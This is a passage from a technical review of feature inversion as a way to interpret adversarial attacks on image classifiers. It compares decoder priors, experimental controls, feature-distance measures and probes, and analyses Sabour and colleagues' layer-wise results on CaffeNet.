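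Colour is also where it is most obvious that a decoder adds information of its own. When Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted hand-designed descriptors computed from greyscale images, the descriptors held no colour information, but the decoder often gave sky, sea and grass the right colours because it had learned what such things usually look like. Sometimes it left a region grey or gave it the wrong colour.

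A decoder trained on clean features receives nothing but the features, so if an attack made them identical to those of a particular gibbon photograph, the decoder would produce the same output as it does for that photograph. If the attacked features fall where no natural photograph's features lie, the decoder has no natural photographs to average, and the picture depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

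When Dosovitskiy and Brox blended the features of two photographs, the decoder for Conv5 returned a simple overlay, while the decoder for FC6 returned a smooth morph from one photograph to the other. They also fed the decoders random features, drawing each one separately from its usual range of values. The Conv5 decoder produced something like abstract art, but the decoders for the fully connected layers produced much more realistic images. A plausible picture from a deep layer is therefore weak evidence that the features were plausible. Attacks are a harder case than either test, because an attacker chooses the direction in which the features move.

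Each layer needs its own decoder, and training took between 15 and 60 passes through the dataset. Once trained, a decoder performs an inversion in about 5 milliseconds, roughly a thousandth of the time the gradient search takes. This speed makes decoders attractive for comparing thousands of attacked images.

### An untrained generator

The deep image prior, which Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky introduced, needs no photographs. It produces the trial image with a convolutional network that has random weights and a fixed random input. The search adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels until the image has the right features. Convolutional generators produce smooth and repeated structure more easily than pixel noise, so that structure tends to appear first.

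With enough iterations, though, the generator can also reproduce noise, so the stopping point acts like a penalty weight. Stopping early favours an object, and running much longer makes it easier for a perturbation to reappear. The inversions of an attacked image and its clean counterpart should therefore use the same number of iterations.

Onoo and colleagues chose this prior to reduce high-frequency artefacts without using a generator trained on other images. One of their results fits the idea that the method resists noise. When they inverted images made of random pixels, their measure of how much feature damage a reconstruction can tolerate was zero at every layer of VGG19. This may be due as much to the network as to the prior, since training did not require the network to distinguish such pixels.

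Like a hand-made penalty, the deep image prior cannot add a gibbon learned from other images to the reconstruction of an attacked image. It is less certain whether the prior separates object from perturbation as reliably as a smoothness penalty, because the random feature noise in Onoo and colleagues' tests has no preferred direction and is much easier to average away than an attack.

### Generators that always draw a photograph

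Another kind of decoder is trained to produce a realistic image instead of an average. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real photographs. The second network would easily detect a blurred average, so the generator has to produce one specific image. If the features fit a panda facing either left or right, the generator draws one of them with convincing fur, and a viewer can't tell from the picture that the direction was a guess.

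Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, address this by drawing many pictures for the same features. Their method has three parts:

1. An autoencoder learns to compress an image into a short code and to rebuild the image from it.
2. An invertible network, which can run in either direction without losing information, takes the code together with the classifier's features. It extracts a remainder, v, that describes whatever the features do not determine. Training gives v a standard normal distribution.
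3. To invert a set of features, one draws v at random, runs the invertible network backwards to get a code, and decodes the code into an image.

Repeating the third step gives a set of pictures. Properties that stay the same across the set come from the features, while the generator supplies the ones that vary. If nine of ten pictures of an attacked panda show different animals, the features no longer determine the animal, even if every picture looks realistic.

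The method samples only codes that are likely for the training images, which Rombach and colleagues note excludes adversarial images. In the two-number example, this corresponds to making λ_v practically infinite. They intend the method to make the effects of an attack visible, and it can do so because the exclusion prevents it from returning the attacked image. The exclusion also means that the method produces a natural-looking image even if no such image would give those features.

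The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. At AlexNet's Conv5, the invertible method scored 23.6 and a GAN-based decoder that Dosovitskiy and Brox published in 2016 scored 25.2. At the class probabilities, the scores were 27.4 and 352.6. The gap at the output is a real improvement in naturalness, but FID does not measure whether a picture matches the features it came from. A thousand probabilities cannot specify the fur, pose and background of a realistic animal, so the generator must have supplied most of these details.

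The choice of training images matters for the same reason. Those scores are for a dataset of carnivorous animals. A generator trained only on carnivores will tend to draw one whatever the features encode, so its images would be badly misleading for an attack whose target is a lorry.

Diffusion decoders have the strongest priors. Neukirch and colleagues built FeatInv on a pretrained text-to-image model and kept its weights frozen. A trainable copy of parts of that model receives the classifier's feature map and adds its output to that of the frozen blocks. For ResNet-50, the map is first enlarged from 7 × 7 to 32 × 32 positions. Every reconstruction uses the same text prompt, which asks for a high-quality, detailed and professional image. Training took 45 to 60 hours per network on two graphics processors, and inverting a different layer would require another training run. Reconstructing 10,000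 images took about 12 hours, or roughly four seconds each.

They describe the results as very accurate and robust. The figures support this for content and layout on clean ImageNet photographs, though the features match only loosely, as already described. In their experiment with averaged feature maps, the pictures looked about as photographic as ordinary generated images but matched the target features poorly. Their FID scores were between 26 and 36, close to the 29 that the text-to-image model achieved when given only the name of a class, yet their typical cosine similarity to the target features was only 0.09 to 0.18, depending on the network.

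There are two kinds of evidence for robustness. First, other classifiers often recognised the same class in the reconstructions. ConvNeXt, for example, gave the expected top prediction for 60% of the images made from ResNet-50's features. Second, the decoder kept the content of artworks, although it changed their style more than that of photographs. Neither test used features that someone had deliberately shifted in a chosen direction.

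Neukirch and colleagues call for a way to detect feature maps that are outside the model's scope, and some of their observations show why it is needed. When they altered part of a feature map, weakening it worked better than strengthening it, and they suspect that the strengthened values exceeded those seen in training. The same problem would arise with an attack that drives some activations unusually high. When they blended two feature maps, the similarity between the requested features and those of the reconstruction was typically lowest at an equal mixture. A similarity well below the usual range for clean images is therefore a useful warning, though a normal value doesn't prove that the picture is right.

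### Networks that need no prior

Engstrom and colleagues wanted to find out whether the network could change instead of the search. They used adversarial training, which minimises

E[ max L(x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

Here L is the classification error for an image x with the correct label y, and the maximum is over all perturbations δ up to a small size ε. A network trained to minimise the error on the worst nearby image, rather than on x itself as in ordinary training, is called robust.

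They repeated the experiment from the beginning of this section on a robust ResNet-50, again without any penalty. This time the search produced images that resembled the photograph whose features it was matching, whichever photograph it started from. It also worked when it started from random noise, and for photographs of classes the network had never seen.

The two-number example shows why. Suppose robust training reduces the sensitivity to noise from 20 to 0.5, so that f = u + 0.5v. With equal weights, inverting f = 1 now gives u = 0.8, and the object appears without any special penalty on noise. To reach f = 1 without the object, an attacker would need v = 2, forty times the earlier perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues found the same pattern when they limited how far the search could move from its starting image. The standard network's features came close to the target's within a small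 distance, while the robust network's did so only when the limit was far larger than the perturbations used in training. Mahendran and Vedaldi had guessed in 2016 that sufficiently regular features might avoid the problem.

Robust features are useful for studying a robust network, but not for examining an attack on a standard one, because the two networks have different weights and compute different features. Passing the attacked panda through the robust network would be misleading. The small perturbation would hardly change that network's features (in the example, v = 0.05 gives f = 0.025), so the inversion would show a normal panda even if the standard network's features had become those of a gibbon. Retraining the standard network to be robust would remove the vulnerability that the examination was meant to explain.

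Engstrom and colleagues, writing about feature visualisation, warn that regularisation may suppress useful features that the network really has. This objection applies to every prior in this section. If a standard network classifies partly by fine texture that people can't see, a smooth reconstruction will leave out that texture for both clean and attacked images.

### Which prior for which question

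| Prior | Cost | What it can add | Likely result for attacked features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a very weak penalty | One search per image | Noise, or whatever the search started from | Noise or the starting image, even if the features match the target's |
| Hand-made penalties | One search per image | Blur and broad shapes | The target if the features are close to a natural target's, otherwise remnants of the source or a mixture |
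| Deep image prior | One search per image, over a generator's weights | Smooth or repeated structure | As for penalties, but dependent on when the search stops |
| Decoder trained on pixel error | Training for each layer, then milliseconds | Typical colours and averaged shapes | A blurred source or target, an overlay, or an unreliable extrapolation |
| GAN or invertible-network decoder | Training a generator on photographs | Realistic detail and whole objects | A natural-looking image, whether or not one fits |
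| Diffusion decoder | Days of training for each network and layer, then seconds | Realistic detail and whole objects | A natural-looking image, possibly with a poor feature match |

Hand-made penalties are the best place to start when testing whether an attack has given a layer the features of a natural target object, because they cannot add the object to the reconstruction. It helps to invert the features of both the attacked image and a real photograph of the target at several penalty weights. If the two sets of features are the same, the object should disappear from both reconstructions at about the same weight. If it disappears from the reconstruction of the attacked image at a much lower weight, that image's features probably resemble the target's only in part.

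A decoder trained on pixel error is better for checking whether the source's colours and layout survive, particularly in the fully connected layers, where the gradient search scatters them. It is also the practical choice for large numbers of images. The deep image prior is a reasonable second check when penalties blur the picture too much and using a generator trained on photographs would mean assuming what the inversion is meant to test.

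Sampling from a generator is well suited to showing how much the features leave undetermined. This requires several draws, and only what they have in common is worth interpreting. A comparison of clean and attacked features should use the same random draws for both, as Neukirch and colleagues did when they compared original and altered feature maps. Otherwise some of the difference between the two pictures will be due to chance.

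Smoothness penalties may not give a legible picture for recent networks, so a diffusion decoder can be the only way to get one. Anyone who uses one should pass its output back through the network under study and report how closely the resulting features match the attacked ones, alongside the same comparison for clean images. If the gibbon appears only in the diffusion decoder's picture and the match is poor, the decoder may well have added it.

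## Setting up the comparison: images, layers, controls and measurements

The comparison needs an inversion of the clean source as a baseline and an inversion of the guide from the same layer, which shows what to expect if the attack has copied the guide's features completely. Sabour and colleagues used both references. Ganeshan and colleagues, whose attacks have no guide, compared attacked images only with their sources. For a label attack, a photograph of the class the network now predicts can stand in for the guide, though several are better than one because the choice of photograph is arbitrary.

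### The procedure in order

1. Choose a source and a guide from different classes, both of which the network classifies correctly.
2. Attack the source. Save the result with whole-number pixel values and check that it still fools the network, because rounding can undo part of a small perturbation.
3. Record the features of the source, guide and attacked images at each chosen layer.
4. Invert each set of features from the same five or so random starting images, with the same penalty weights and number of iterations.
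5. Pass every reconstruction back through the network and report how far its features are from the ones it should match.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the control images.

The choice of pair matters because a blurred reconstruction could pass for either image if the two look alike. Pandas and gibbons both have fur and faces with dark patches, so a lorry would make a better guide. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, picked a target class at random for each source. From a small library of photographs of that class, they used the one whose features were furthest from the source's at the layer under attack. This should make the two objects easy to tell apart, but it also favours unusual guides. Sabour and colleagues drew their pairs at random. Either rule is fine if the experimenter fixes the pairs before looking at any reconstruction.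 Otherwise it is too easy to publish only the pair in which the target shows up clearly.

Several starting images are necessary because a single search returns only one of many pre-images. Mahendran and Vedaldi show five reconstructions of one photograph from its 1,000 class scores, and the reconstructions look different although they are practically equivalent to the network. If five inversions of the clean source differ from one another as much as they differ from the attacked image's inversions, the pictures give no evidence of a change. Using the same five starting images throughout removes one source of chance differences. Three images, three layers and five starts make 45 searches, which would take under five minutes at six seconds each.

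The penalty weight can vary between layers but not between images at the same layer. If it is increased for the attacked image to improve an ugly picture, the stronger penalty alone could make the target object appear.

For the feature error in step 5, the best divisor is the average distance between clean photographs, which Mahendran and Vedaldi used in 2014. Dividing by the size of each image's own features can mislead. If an attack doubles the length of the feature vector from 50 to 100, a remaining distance of 10 falls from 20% to 10% of that length without the search getting any closer.

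### Which layers to invert

Four layers are a reasonable minimum: an early convolution, a middle one, the last layer with a spatial grid, and the layer that feeds the class scores. In CaffeNet these could be Conv2, Conv3, Pool5 and FC7. If the attack targets an inner layer, the set should include that layer and one layer on each side of it.

The early layer is partly a check on the method. A small perturbation should leave the reconstruction from this layer close to the source image. If the source is unrecognisable in that reconstruction, the settings are probably wrong or the perturbation budget is too large.

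Inverting a single layer isn't enough because the result can change with depth. Sabour and colleagues' reconstructions went from source-like to guide-like with depth, so one layer could have supported either conclusion. Target content doesn't always increase with depth, either. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) trained small classifiers to estimate, from one layer's features, the probability that an image belongs to a given class. Attacks on an early layer raised the target class's probability most in the early layers and less in the deeper ones. Attacks on the output raised it most in the last layers. Inverting only FC7 could therefore miss most of the effect of an early-layer attack, and inverting only Conv3 could miss the effect of an attack on the output.

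Later that year, the same group found a third pattern when they attacked up to five inner layers at once (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*). The target's probability rose strongly in the middle of the network but fell sharply in the last few layers, unless the attack also optimised the class scores.

### Controls and what each rules out

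A clear difference between the reconstructions of the source and the attacked image may still have little to do with the attack's target. Four controls help to exclude other explanations: random noise, a failed attack, a different guide and a different budget. The first two are proposed here and are not established practice. Published studies of attacks have varied the guide and the budget, but mainly to measure success rates rather than to check inversions.

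Random noise of the same size tests whether any change of that magnitude would alter the picture. Noise with the same limit per pixel value can still be smaller overall. If it is spread evenly between −10 and 10, its root-mean-square value is about 5.8, whereas an attack that pushes nearly every pixel value to the limit has one close to 10. Shuffling the attack's perturbation among the pixels preserves its values but destroys its texture. Subtracting the perturbation from the source instead of adding it preserves the texture too. If the target object appears after either change, the attack's particular direction did not produce it.

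A failed attack uses the same algorithm and the full budget but doesn't get the target label. This control tests whether optimised noise makes target content appear in the inversion even when the network doesn't classify the image as the target. Some target content may still appear because an attack can fall just short of the decision boundary, so it is more useful to compare how much appears than to check whether any does.

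The closest published equivalent is in the follow-up by Inkawhich and colleagues. They generated adversarial images with a label attack on ResNet-50 and passed them through DenseNet-121, which assigned the target label to only 3.0% of them. The target's probability rose in the last few layers of ResNet-50 but hardly at all in DenseNet-121. DenseNet-121 still misclassified 44.7% of the images, so the attack did not fail completely, and the measurements came from classifiers rather than inversions.

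A guide from another class tests whether the reconstruction depends on the target. Suppose an attacked panda gives a reconstruction with a gibbon-like face. If a second attack on the same panda, with a lorry as the guide, gives a similar face, the face is probably a distorted panda or something the layer tends to return for any input. A second guide from the same class as the first tests whether the features copy one particular photograph or only its general type. Inkawhich and colleagues attacked each source towards nine other classes in their first 2020 study and towards five random ones in the follow-up.

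Testing several perturbation budgets shows whether the result depends on one particular setting. Inkawhich and colleagues used budgets of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the largest was about 18 grey levels out of 255. The success of every attack they tested rose with the budget, and one would expect the target content in an inversion study to increase in the same way. The zero budget is a useful control because it runs the whole procedure without a perturbation. If its reconstruction and the source's begin from the same starting image, any difference between them must come from a mistake or from randomness in the search.

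Comparisons between attacks also need equal budgets. Ganeshan and colleagues allowed each attack 8 grey levels and ten steps of one level each, and averaged their feature measurements over 1,000 images.

### Inverting only some positions or channels

If the comparison does show a change, one can look for its location by inverting part of a layer. The feature term then includes only a chosen subset S:

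‖φ_S(σx) − φ_{0,S}‖² / ‖φ_{0,S}‖².

The search ignores all other features, and the smoothness penalty flattens any part of the picture that S does not constrain.

Mahendran and Vedaldi did this with the central 5 × 5 positions of each CaffeNet layer. The area that such a block can depend on has a width of

r + 4s,

where r is the receptive field of one feature and s is the stride. From Conv3 onwards s is 16 pixels, up to the last pooling. The width is therefore 99 + 64 = 163 pixels for Conv3 and 163 + 64 = 227 pixels, the entire image, for Conv5. In some layers, the content that came back occupied a much smaller area than this limit, so position can still be informative at Conv5.

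One could invert the features over an attacked panda's head separately from those over the background. If the first inversion showed a gibbon's face and the second showed the original leaves, that would suggest a local change. The source and guide images need to be inverted from the same positions for comparison, since a subset of the features leaves more of the reconstruction to the prior. A 5 × 5 block of Conv3, for example, has 9,600 features, about 15% of the layer.

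A layer can also be divided by channel. CaffeNet processes two groups of channels separately until after the second normalisation step. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each group on its own and found that one carried mostly coarse colour and the other fine variations in brightness. Adversarial perturbations contain a lot of fine detail, so inverting the groups separately could show whether the perturbations affect the brightness group more. Both experiments used clean photographs, so applying them to attacked images is again a proposal.

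Most networks have no such ready-made groups, but one can instead invert the channels that changed most. It is safer to choose these channels on one set of attacked images and invert them on another, because using the same images for both makes a dramatic picture more likely.

### Guided feature inversion

Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, developed a method that returns a mask of the important region instead of a new picture. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel and blends the input image x with a blurred copy p:

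Φ(x, m) = x · m + p · (1 − m).

The method looks for a small mask that preserves the features:

minimise ‖φ(Φ(x, m)) − φ(x)‖² + α · mean(m).

A mask of 1 everywhere would match the features perfectly but incur the largest area penalty. The search therefore keeps the parts of the image that the layer's features depend on and blurs the rest.

Masks with a free value at each pixel tended to break up into noisy patches. Du and colleagues avoid this by building the mask from a weighted sum of the network's feature maps, enlarged to the size of the image. In VGG-19, they use the 512 maps of the last convolution and match the features at the pooling layer that follows. A penalty on the sum of the weights replaces the area penalty and keeps the number of maps in use small. After 10 iterations, a second stage of 70 iterations adjusts the weights to raise the probability of one chosen class in the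 masked image and lower it in the complementary image, which contains what the mask left out.

On the ImageNet validation set, a box drawn around the masked region did not overlap enough with the annotated object in 38.2% of cases, compared with 41.7% for a simple gradient saliency map. Using feature maps from the preceding convolution made a much larger difference, raising the error to 49.2%.

Du and colleagues also tested their method on one attacked image. VGG-19 labelled the original "trailer truck" with 95.8% confidence and the attacked version "container ship" with 48.0%. A mask for "trailer truck" still located the truck, and they conclude that the method is quite robust to attack, but one image is weak evidence for that. They also gave the second stage the correct label, so the result shows that the method can find the truck when given its label, not that the truck dominates the attacked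 features.

A mask can only select from pixels already in the image. The attacked photograph contains a truck and no ship, so the mask would fall on some part of that scene even if the features had become those of a ship. The mask shows which parts of the image the features depend on, and can complement an ordinary inversion, which gives a better idea of what those features describe. A useful comparison would run the first stage alone on the source and attacked images, then the second stage on the attacked image for both labels.

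### Measuring the features themselves

Measurements on the features need no image prior and can cover thousands of images. Sabour and colleagues use the distance ratio

d(attacked, guide) / d(source, guide),

where d is the Euclidean distance between two sets of features. It is 1 if the attack has changed nothing and 0 if it has copied the guide exactly. Suppose that a layer has only two features, with values (0, 0) for the source, (4, 3) for the guide and (3, 2) for the attacked image. Then

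d(attacked, guide) = √(1² + 1²) = 1.41

d(source, guide) = √(4² + 3²) = 5

and the ratio is 1.41/5 = 0.28.

A ratio below 0.5 guarantees that the attacked features are closer to the guide than to the source, but features with a ratio above 0.5 can also be closer to the guide. For example, attacked features of (4, −1) would have a ratio of 0.8 and still be slightly closer to the guide. It therefore helps to report d(attacked, source) / d(source, guide) as well. For (3, 2) this second ratio is 0.72, and the two ratios add up to almost exactly 1, which means that the attack has moved the features nearly straight towards the guide. For (4, −1) they add up to 1.62, so much of the movement was in another direction.

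These distances also give a scale for judging a reconstruction's feature error. If the search for the attacked features (3, 2) stops at a distance of 1.5, the reconstruction is a worse match than the guide photograph, which is only 1.41 away. A reconstruction that looks like the guide would then be weak evidence about whether the attacked features differ from the guide's, because the error is larger than the distance between them.

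The cosine distance is 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding features. Between (3, 2) and (4, 3) it is 1 − 18/18.03, or about 0.002, which makes the match look almost perfect. It depends only on direction, so doubling the attacked features to (6, 4) leaves it unchanged but raises the distance ratio from 0.28 to 0.45. For the source at (0, 0) the cosine distance is undefined, because that point has no direction. Ganeshan and colleagues add a rank-based distance, which sorts the features by size and averages how far the attack shifts them in the order, so one enormous activation has little effect on it.

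Sabour and colleagues also looked at nearest neighbours, which depend less on how spread out the features are. They found the three training images closest to the attacked image in feature space, excluding the guide, and the three closest to the guide. They then counted how many images the two sets shared. If the sets share all three, the attacked image lies among the same photographs as the guide.

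They used a further measure to test whether attacked features are typical of natural photographs near the guide. It takes 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours as reference points x_i and averages the cosine between two directions, one from the attacked features z and one from the guide g:

Ω(z, g) = (1/15) Σ cos(x_i − z, x_i − g).

The maximum is 1, for a point that behaves like the guide. The guide's remaining near neighbours, and its neighbours ranked 41st to 50th, provide comparison values for ordinary photographs at known distances from it.

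The average features of each class can serve as reference points for a label attack, which has no guide. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) compares an image's features with these averages, or class centres, from layer to layer in ResNet-20, a small residual network. The idea is that clean images stay close to the centre of their own class, while attacked images correlate more with the wrong class in the last layers.

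The overlap of active units depends only on which activations are above zero after a ReLU, regardless of their size. A common definition divides the number of units active for both images by the number active for at least one. If units 1 to 4 are active for the source, 4 to 7 for the guide and 3 to 7 for the attacked image, the attacked image's overlap is 4/5 = 0.80 with the guide and 2/7 = 0.29 with the source. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares these on-off patterns between original and attacked images, layer by layer and separately for each class.

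An attack may add features without removing the old ones, so it is also useful to count the active units. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) does this in ResNet-18 with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Images attacked with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step label attack, activated about 1.3 times as many features as clean images at the first convolution, but only 1.02 times as many in the last group of layers. Images attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, activated 1.1 to 1.4 times as many through most of the network and 2.8 times as many in the last group. Two attacks can therefore look similar in the early layers and very different at the end, which is another reason to measure several layers.

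The number of extra features alone doesn't show whether they describe the target, the source or nothing in particular. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images may also work poorly on attacked ones. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) checks for this before comparing clean and attacked images in a vision transformer and describes its layer-by-layer results as preliminary.

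### Probes

Distances and overlaps measure similarity to particular images, while a probe estimates whether a layer's features indicate a particular class. The first 2020 study by Inkawhich and colleagues is the most detailed example of probing attacked images. Its Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) is unrelated to the Feature Disruptive Attack of Ganeshan and colleagues.

The comparison used three networks with fixed weights and ten ImageNet classes, including grey owl, bulldog, cannon and fire truck. Each combination of layer and class had its own probe, a separately trained network with two hidden layers of 200 units and one output. The output estimates the probability that the features come from an image of that class, p(y = c | φ(x)). The training images came from all of ImageNet, so each probe had to distinguish its class from the other 999.

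They then measured what they call disruption:

p(y = target | φ(x + δ)) − p(y = target | φ(x)).

A value of 0.6 at a layer means the attack has raised the probe's probability for the target class by 60 percentage points. Subtracting the clean value matters because a probe may already give the target some probability on the clean image, especially in an early layer or when the original and target classes are similar.

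The main experiments used a budget of 16 grey levels and ten iterations. In the table, the best layer is the one at which an attack most often made the other two networks predict the target class. The last column gives the largest average disruption at any layer of those two networks.

| Network attacked | Layers probed | Best layer to attack | Target label in the other networks | Largest disruption there |
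|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 14 | End of the third block | 34% | About 80 points |
| ResNet-50 | 14 | Fifth of six units in the third group | 18% | About 80 points |
| VGG-19 | 10 | Second convolution of the last group | 2.3% | About 40 points |

Attacks on these best layers caused high disruption throughout the networks, while attacks on the output mainly affected the last layers of the attacked network. An inversion at a middle layer should therefore be more likely to show the target when the attack was on one of the best layers, although the study made no inversions to test this.

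A probe can reveal a change that is too small to see in a picture. For example, the target's probability might rise by an average of 20 points over 1,000 images without any single blurred reconstruction looking different. Because each probe covers only one class, the source and target probabilities can also both be high. This would suggest that the attack has added target content without erasing the source, which is difficult to judge from a picture with ambiguous shapes. Disruption records only the target, so the source's probability is worth reporting too.

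Probes are also neural networks, so an attack can fool them as well. Inkawhich and colleagues' attack adjusts the image to raise the target probe's output at one layer, which makes a high value at that layer almost automatic. The evidence therefore comes from the probes at the other layers, which the attack did not use.

A probe may also extract information that the network does not use. For 500 images, Inkawhich and colleagues compared the probes' probabilities over the ten classes with the network's own. Agreement was low in early layers and rose sharply only after the best layer to attack. Yet all layers, even those near the input, separated the classes to some extent. A probe on an early layer may therefore detect a class from cues that have little influence on the final label.

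The size of the probes is a practical problem. The last pooling layer of VGG-19 has 25,088 features, so the first hidden layer of one probe needs about five million weights. The follow-up study instead used probes with two small convolutional layers, which need far fewer weights.

A probe can detect only the classes it was trained on. An inversion might show that the features of an attacked panda image now resemble those of a tree trunk, which probes for "panda" and "gibbon" would miss.

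### Checking what is in the picture

People who know that the target is a gibbon are likely to see one in a blurred reconstruction. Raters should therefore not know the target, and they should see reconstructions of the source, guide, attacked and control images in random order. Each rater picks from a fixed list of classes that includes "nothing recognisable". A rater guessing among ten equally likely classes would name the target for about two of 20 attacked images on average, and for seven or more in only about one in 400 such tests. The 20 reconstructions should come from different attacked images, because repeated inversions of the same image are not independent evidence.

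Mahendran and Vedaldi's raters compared only penalty strengths, so asking raters to identify the target of an attack is a proposal.

An automatic classifier can do the same job on a larger scale, but it can't be the network under attack, because that network tends to give the target label to any close feature match. Neukirch and colleagues checked their reconstructions of clean images with separately trained classifiers, and the same approach should work here with two precautions.

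First, the independent classifier should label the attacked image as its source class. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified 54% of their attacked images on average, though usually not as the guide's class. If the classifier labels the attacked image a panda and its reconstruction a gibbon, the inversion has turned something in the features into visible gibbon-like content.

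The classifier also needs to be tested on reconstructions of clean guide images, because blurred pictures differ from the photographs it learned from. A 25% recognition rate for the attacked images would be close to the best one could expect if the classifier recognised the gibbon in only 30% of the clean reconstructions, but poor if it recognised the gibbon in 90% of them.

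## When the attack copies a target's features: the target object appears with depth

Feature-matching attacks are the easiest to study by inversion, because inverting the guide image's features shows what a completely successful attack would look like. With a limited perturbation budget, the features usually end up somewhere between the source's and the guide's, and how close they get to the guide's depends heavily on the layer.

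### Three attacks on CaffeNet, inverted layer by layer

For a source I_s, a guide I_g and a chosen layer k, Sabour and colleagues look for the image I that solves

minimise ‖φ_k(I) − φ_k(I_g)‖², with no pixel value more than ε away from its value in I_s.

Separate attacks on Conv3, Pool5 and FC7 produced three attacked images for each pair of source and guide. Inverting all five images from each of the three layers gave 15 pictures per pair, nine of them from attacked images. The paper shows one pair in the main text and five more in the supplement.

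The inverted images look like the source at shallow layers and like the guide at deeper ones, and in almost all cases the change begins at the layer under attack. The table shows this pattern, though individual pairs can differ from it.

| Attack aimed at | Inverted from Conv3 | Inverted from Pool5 | Inverted from FC7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv3 | Mixture of source and guide | Guide | Guide |
| Pool5 | Source | Guide | Guide |
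| FC7 | Source | Source | Guide |

Much of this follows from how the layers are connected. Pool5 and FC7 receive input only through Conv3, so an attack that made the Conv3 features identical to the guide's would make all later features identical too. An attack on FC7 doesn't have to match the guide's Conv3 features. It can use any Conv3 features that lead to the right FC7 output, and since the pixels have to stay close to the source, the Conv3 features tend to stay close to the source's as well.

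The mixture at Conv3 is more informative than the source-like pictures below it in the table. An attack on FC7 doesn't need to change Conv3 more than is necessary to change FC7. The attack on Conv3 was meant to replace everything at that layer but only partly succeeded, even though it probably had the largest perturbation limit. Sabour and colleagues raise the limit for lower layers, and their example attacks allow 5 grey levels for FC7, 10 for Pool5 and 15 for Conv3.

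Six pairs is a small sample, and the researchers judged the pictures by eye, knowing which object to expect. Readers can, however, check each picture against the inversions of the source and guide.

The review by Wiyatno and colleagues reports only that the inverted images resembled the target images. That description fits the upper layers, but inverting an FC7 attack from Conv3 shows the source image. Someone who had read only the review might see this and wrongly conclude that the attack or the inversion had failed.

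### What the measurements add to the pictures

The predicted labels match the FC7 pictures. In attacks at FC7 on 100 random pairs, with a budget of 10, CaffeNet predicted the guide's class in 95% of cases and never the source's. Other networks, including GoogLeNet and versions of AlexNet trained to recognise places, predicted the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases.

The distance ratio, d(attacked, guide) / d(source, guide), shows how far the attack moved the image's features toward the guide's. Each column below shows results for attacks aimed at that column's layer. Norm2 is the normalisation step after the second convolution.

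| Budget (grey levels) | Conv2 | Norm2 | FC7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

An FC7 attack with 5 grey levels gets closer to its guide than a Conv2 attack with 25. The ratio also gives a minimum for the distance from the source, since

d(attacked, source) ≥ d(source, guide) − d(attacked, guide).

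At a budget of 10, the FC7 features are therefore at least 88% of the source–guide distance away from the source's features. For Conv2, they are at least 34% of that distance away.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from FC7 missed their target features by 17.1% of the average distance between two photographs. At a budget of 10, the attacked features are only about 12% of such a distance from the guide's. Because this gap is smaller than the search error, an FC7 inversion should look like the guide's and can't reveal how the two still differ. At Conv2 the search error was 12.4% and the gap is 66%, so source content could still show in the inversion. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different photographs, but the gap at Conv2 is much larger than the error.

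The FC7 result also holds across the more than 20,000 pairs that Sabour and colleagues measured at this layer, far more images than anyone has inverted. With a budget of 5, the attack brought the ratio below 0.8 in 99.9% of pairs. With a budget of 10, only 8% of attacked images stayed closer to their source than two photographs of the source's class typically are to each other.

In CaffeNet, 71% of attacked images also had exactly the same three nearest neighbours among the training images as the guide, and 95% had at least two in common. The proportion sharing all three was 72% for AlexNet, 87% for GoogLeNet and 91% for the AlexNet trained on places. Each figure comes from 100 pairs and a budget of 10.

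Sabour and colleagues tested whether the attacked features were typical of those neighbours or only close to them. They fitted a Gaussian model to 15 of the guide's neighbours and measured how probable the attacked features were under it. At both FC7 and Pool5, the attacked features looked like ordinary members of the neighbourhood, and the direction-based test described earlier gave the same result. A search with a smoothness penalty could therefore plausibly match these features with a natural-looking image.

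### Why depth helps the attacker

The number of values to match is one plausible reason, but it can't be the whole explanation. Conv2 outputs more numbers than the attacker has pixel values to adjust, while FC7 outputs only 4,096. Yet Norm2 outputs 43,264, less than a quarter as many as Conv2, and the ratios for the two layers are almost identical. Conv3 outputs 64,896 and still allowed a closer match than Norm2. Sabour and colleagues conclude that the relation between a layer's size and the attack's success is not straightforward.

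The size of the receptive field probably matters too. A Conv2 feature depends on a patch 51 pixels across, or 7,803 pixel values, and its neighbours depend on overlapping patches, so a pixel change that brings one feature closer to the target may push a neighbouring feature further away. An FC7 feature depends on the whole image, about 20 times as many values, so small changes across the image can add up. A Norm2 feature depends on a patch only slightly wider than Conv2's, which would fit the two layers' similar ratios.

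Adding up is not enough, however, if the network's response to the pixels is treated as fixed. Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image,

φ(I) ≈ φ(I_s) + J (I − I_s),

where J contains the derivative of every feature with respect to every pixel value. They then ran the same attack on the approximation. The resulting images never got closer to the guide than 80% of the original distance at FC7, and a larger budget did not reliably help. The ordinary attack reaches 12% there with 10 grey levels. The linear version holds fixed which ReLUs are active and which position wins in each pooling block. The real attack can change these as it goes, and every change alters what the later layers respond to. This seems to be where much of the extra movement comes from.

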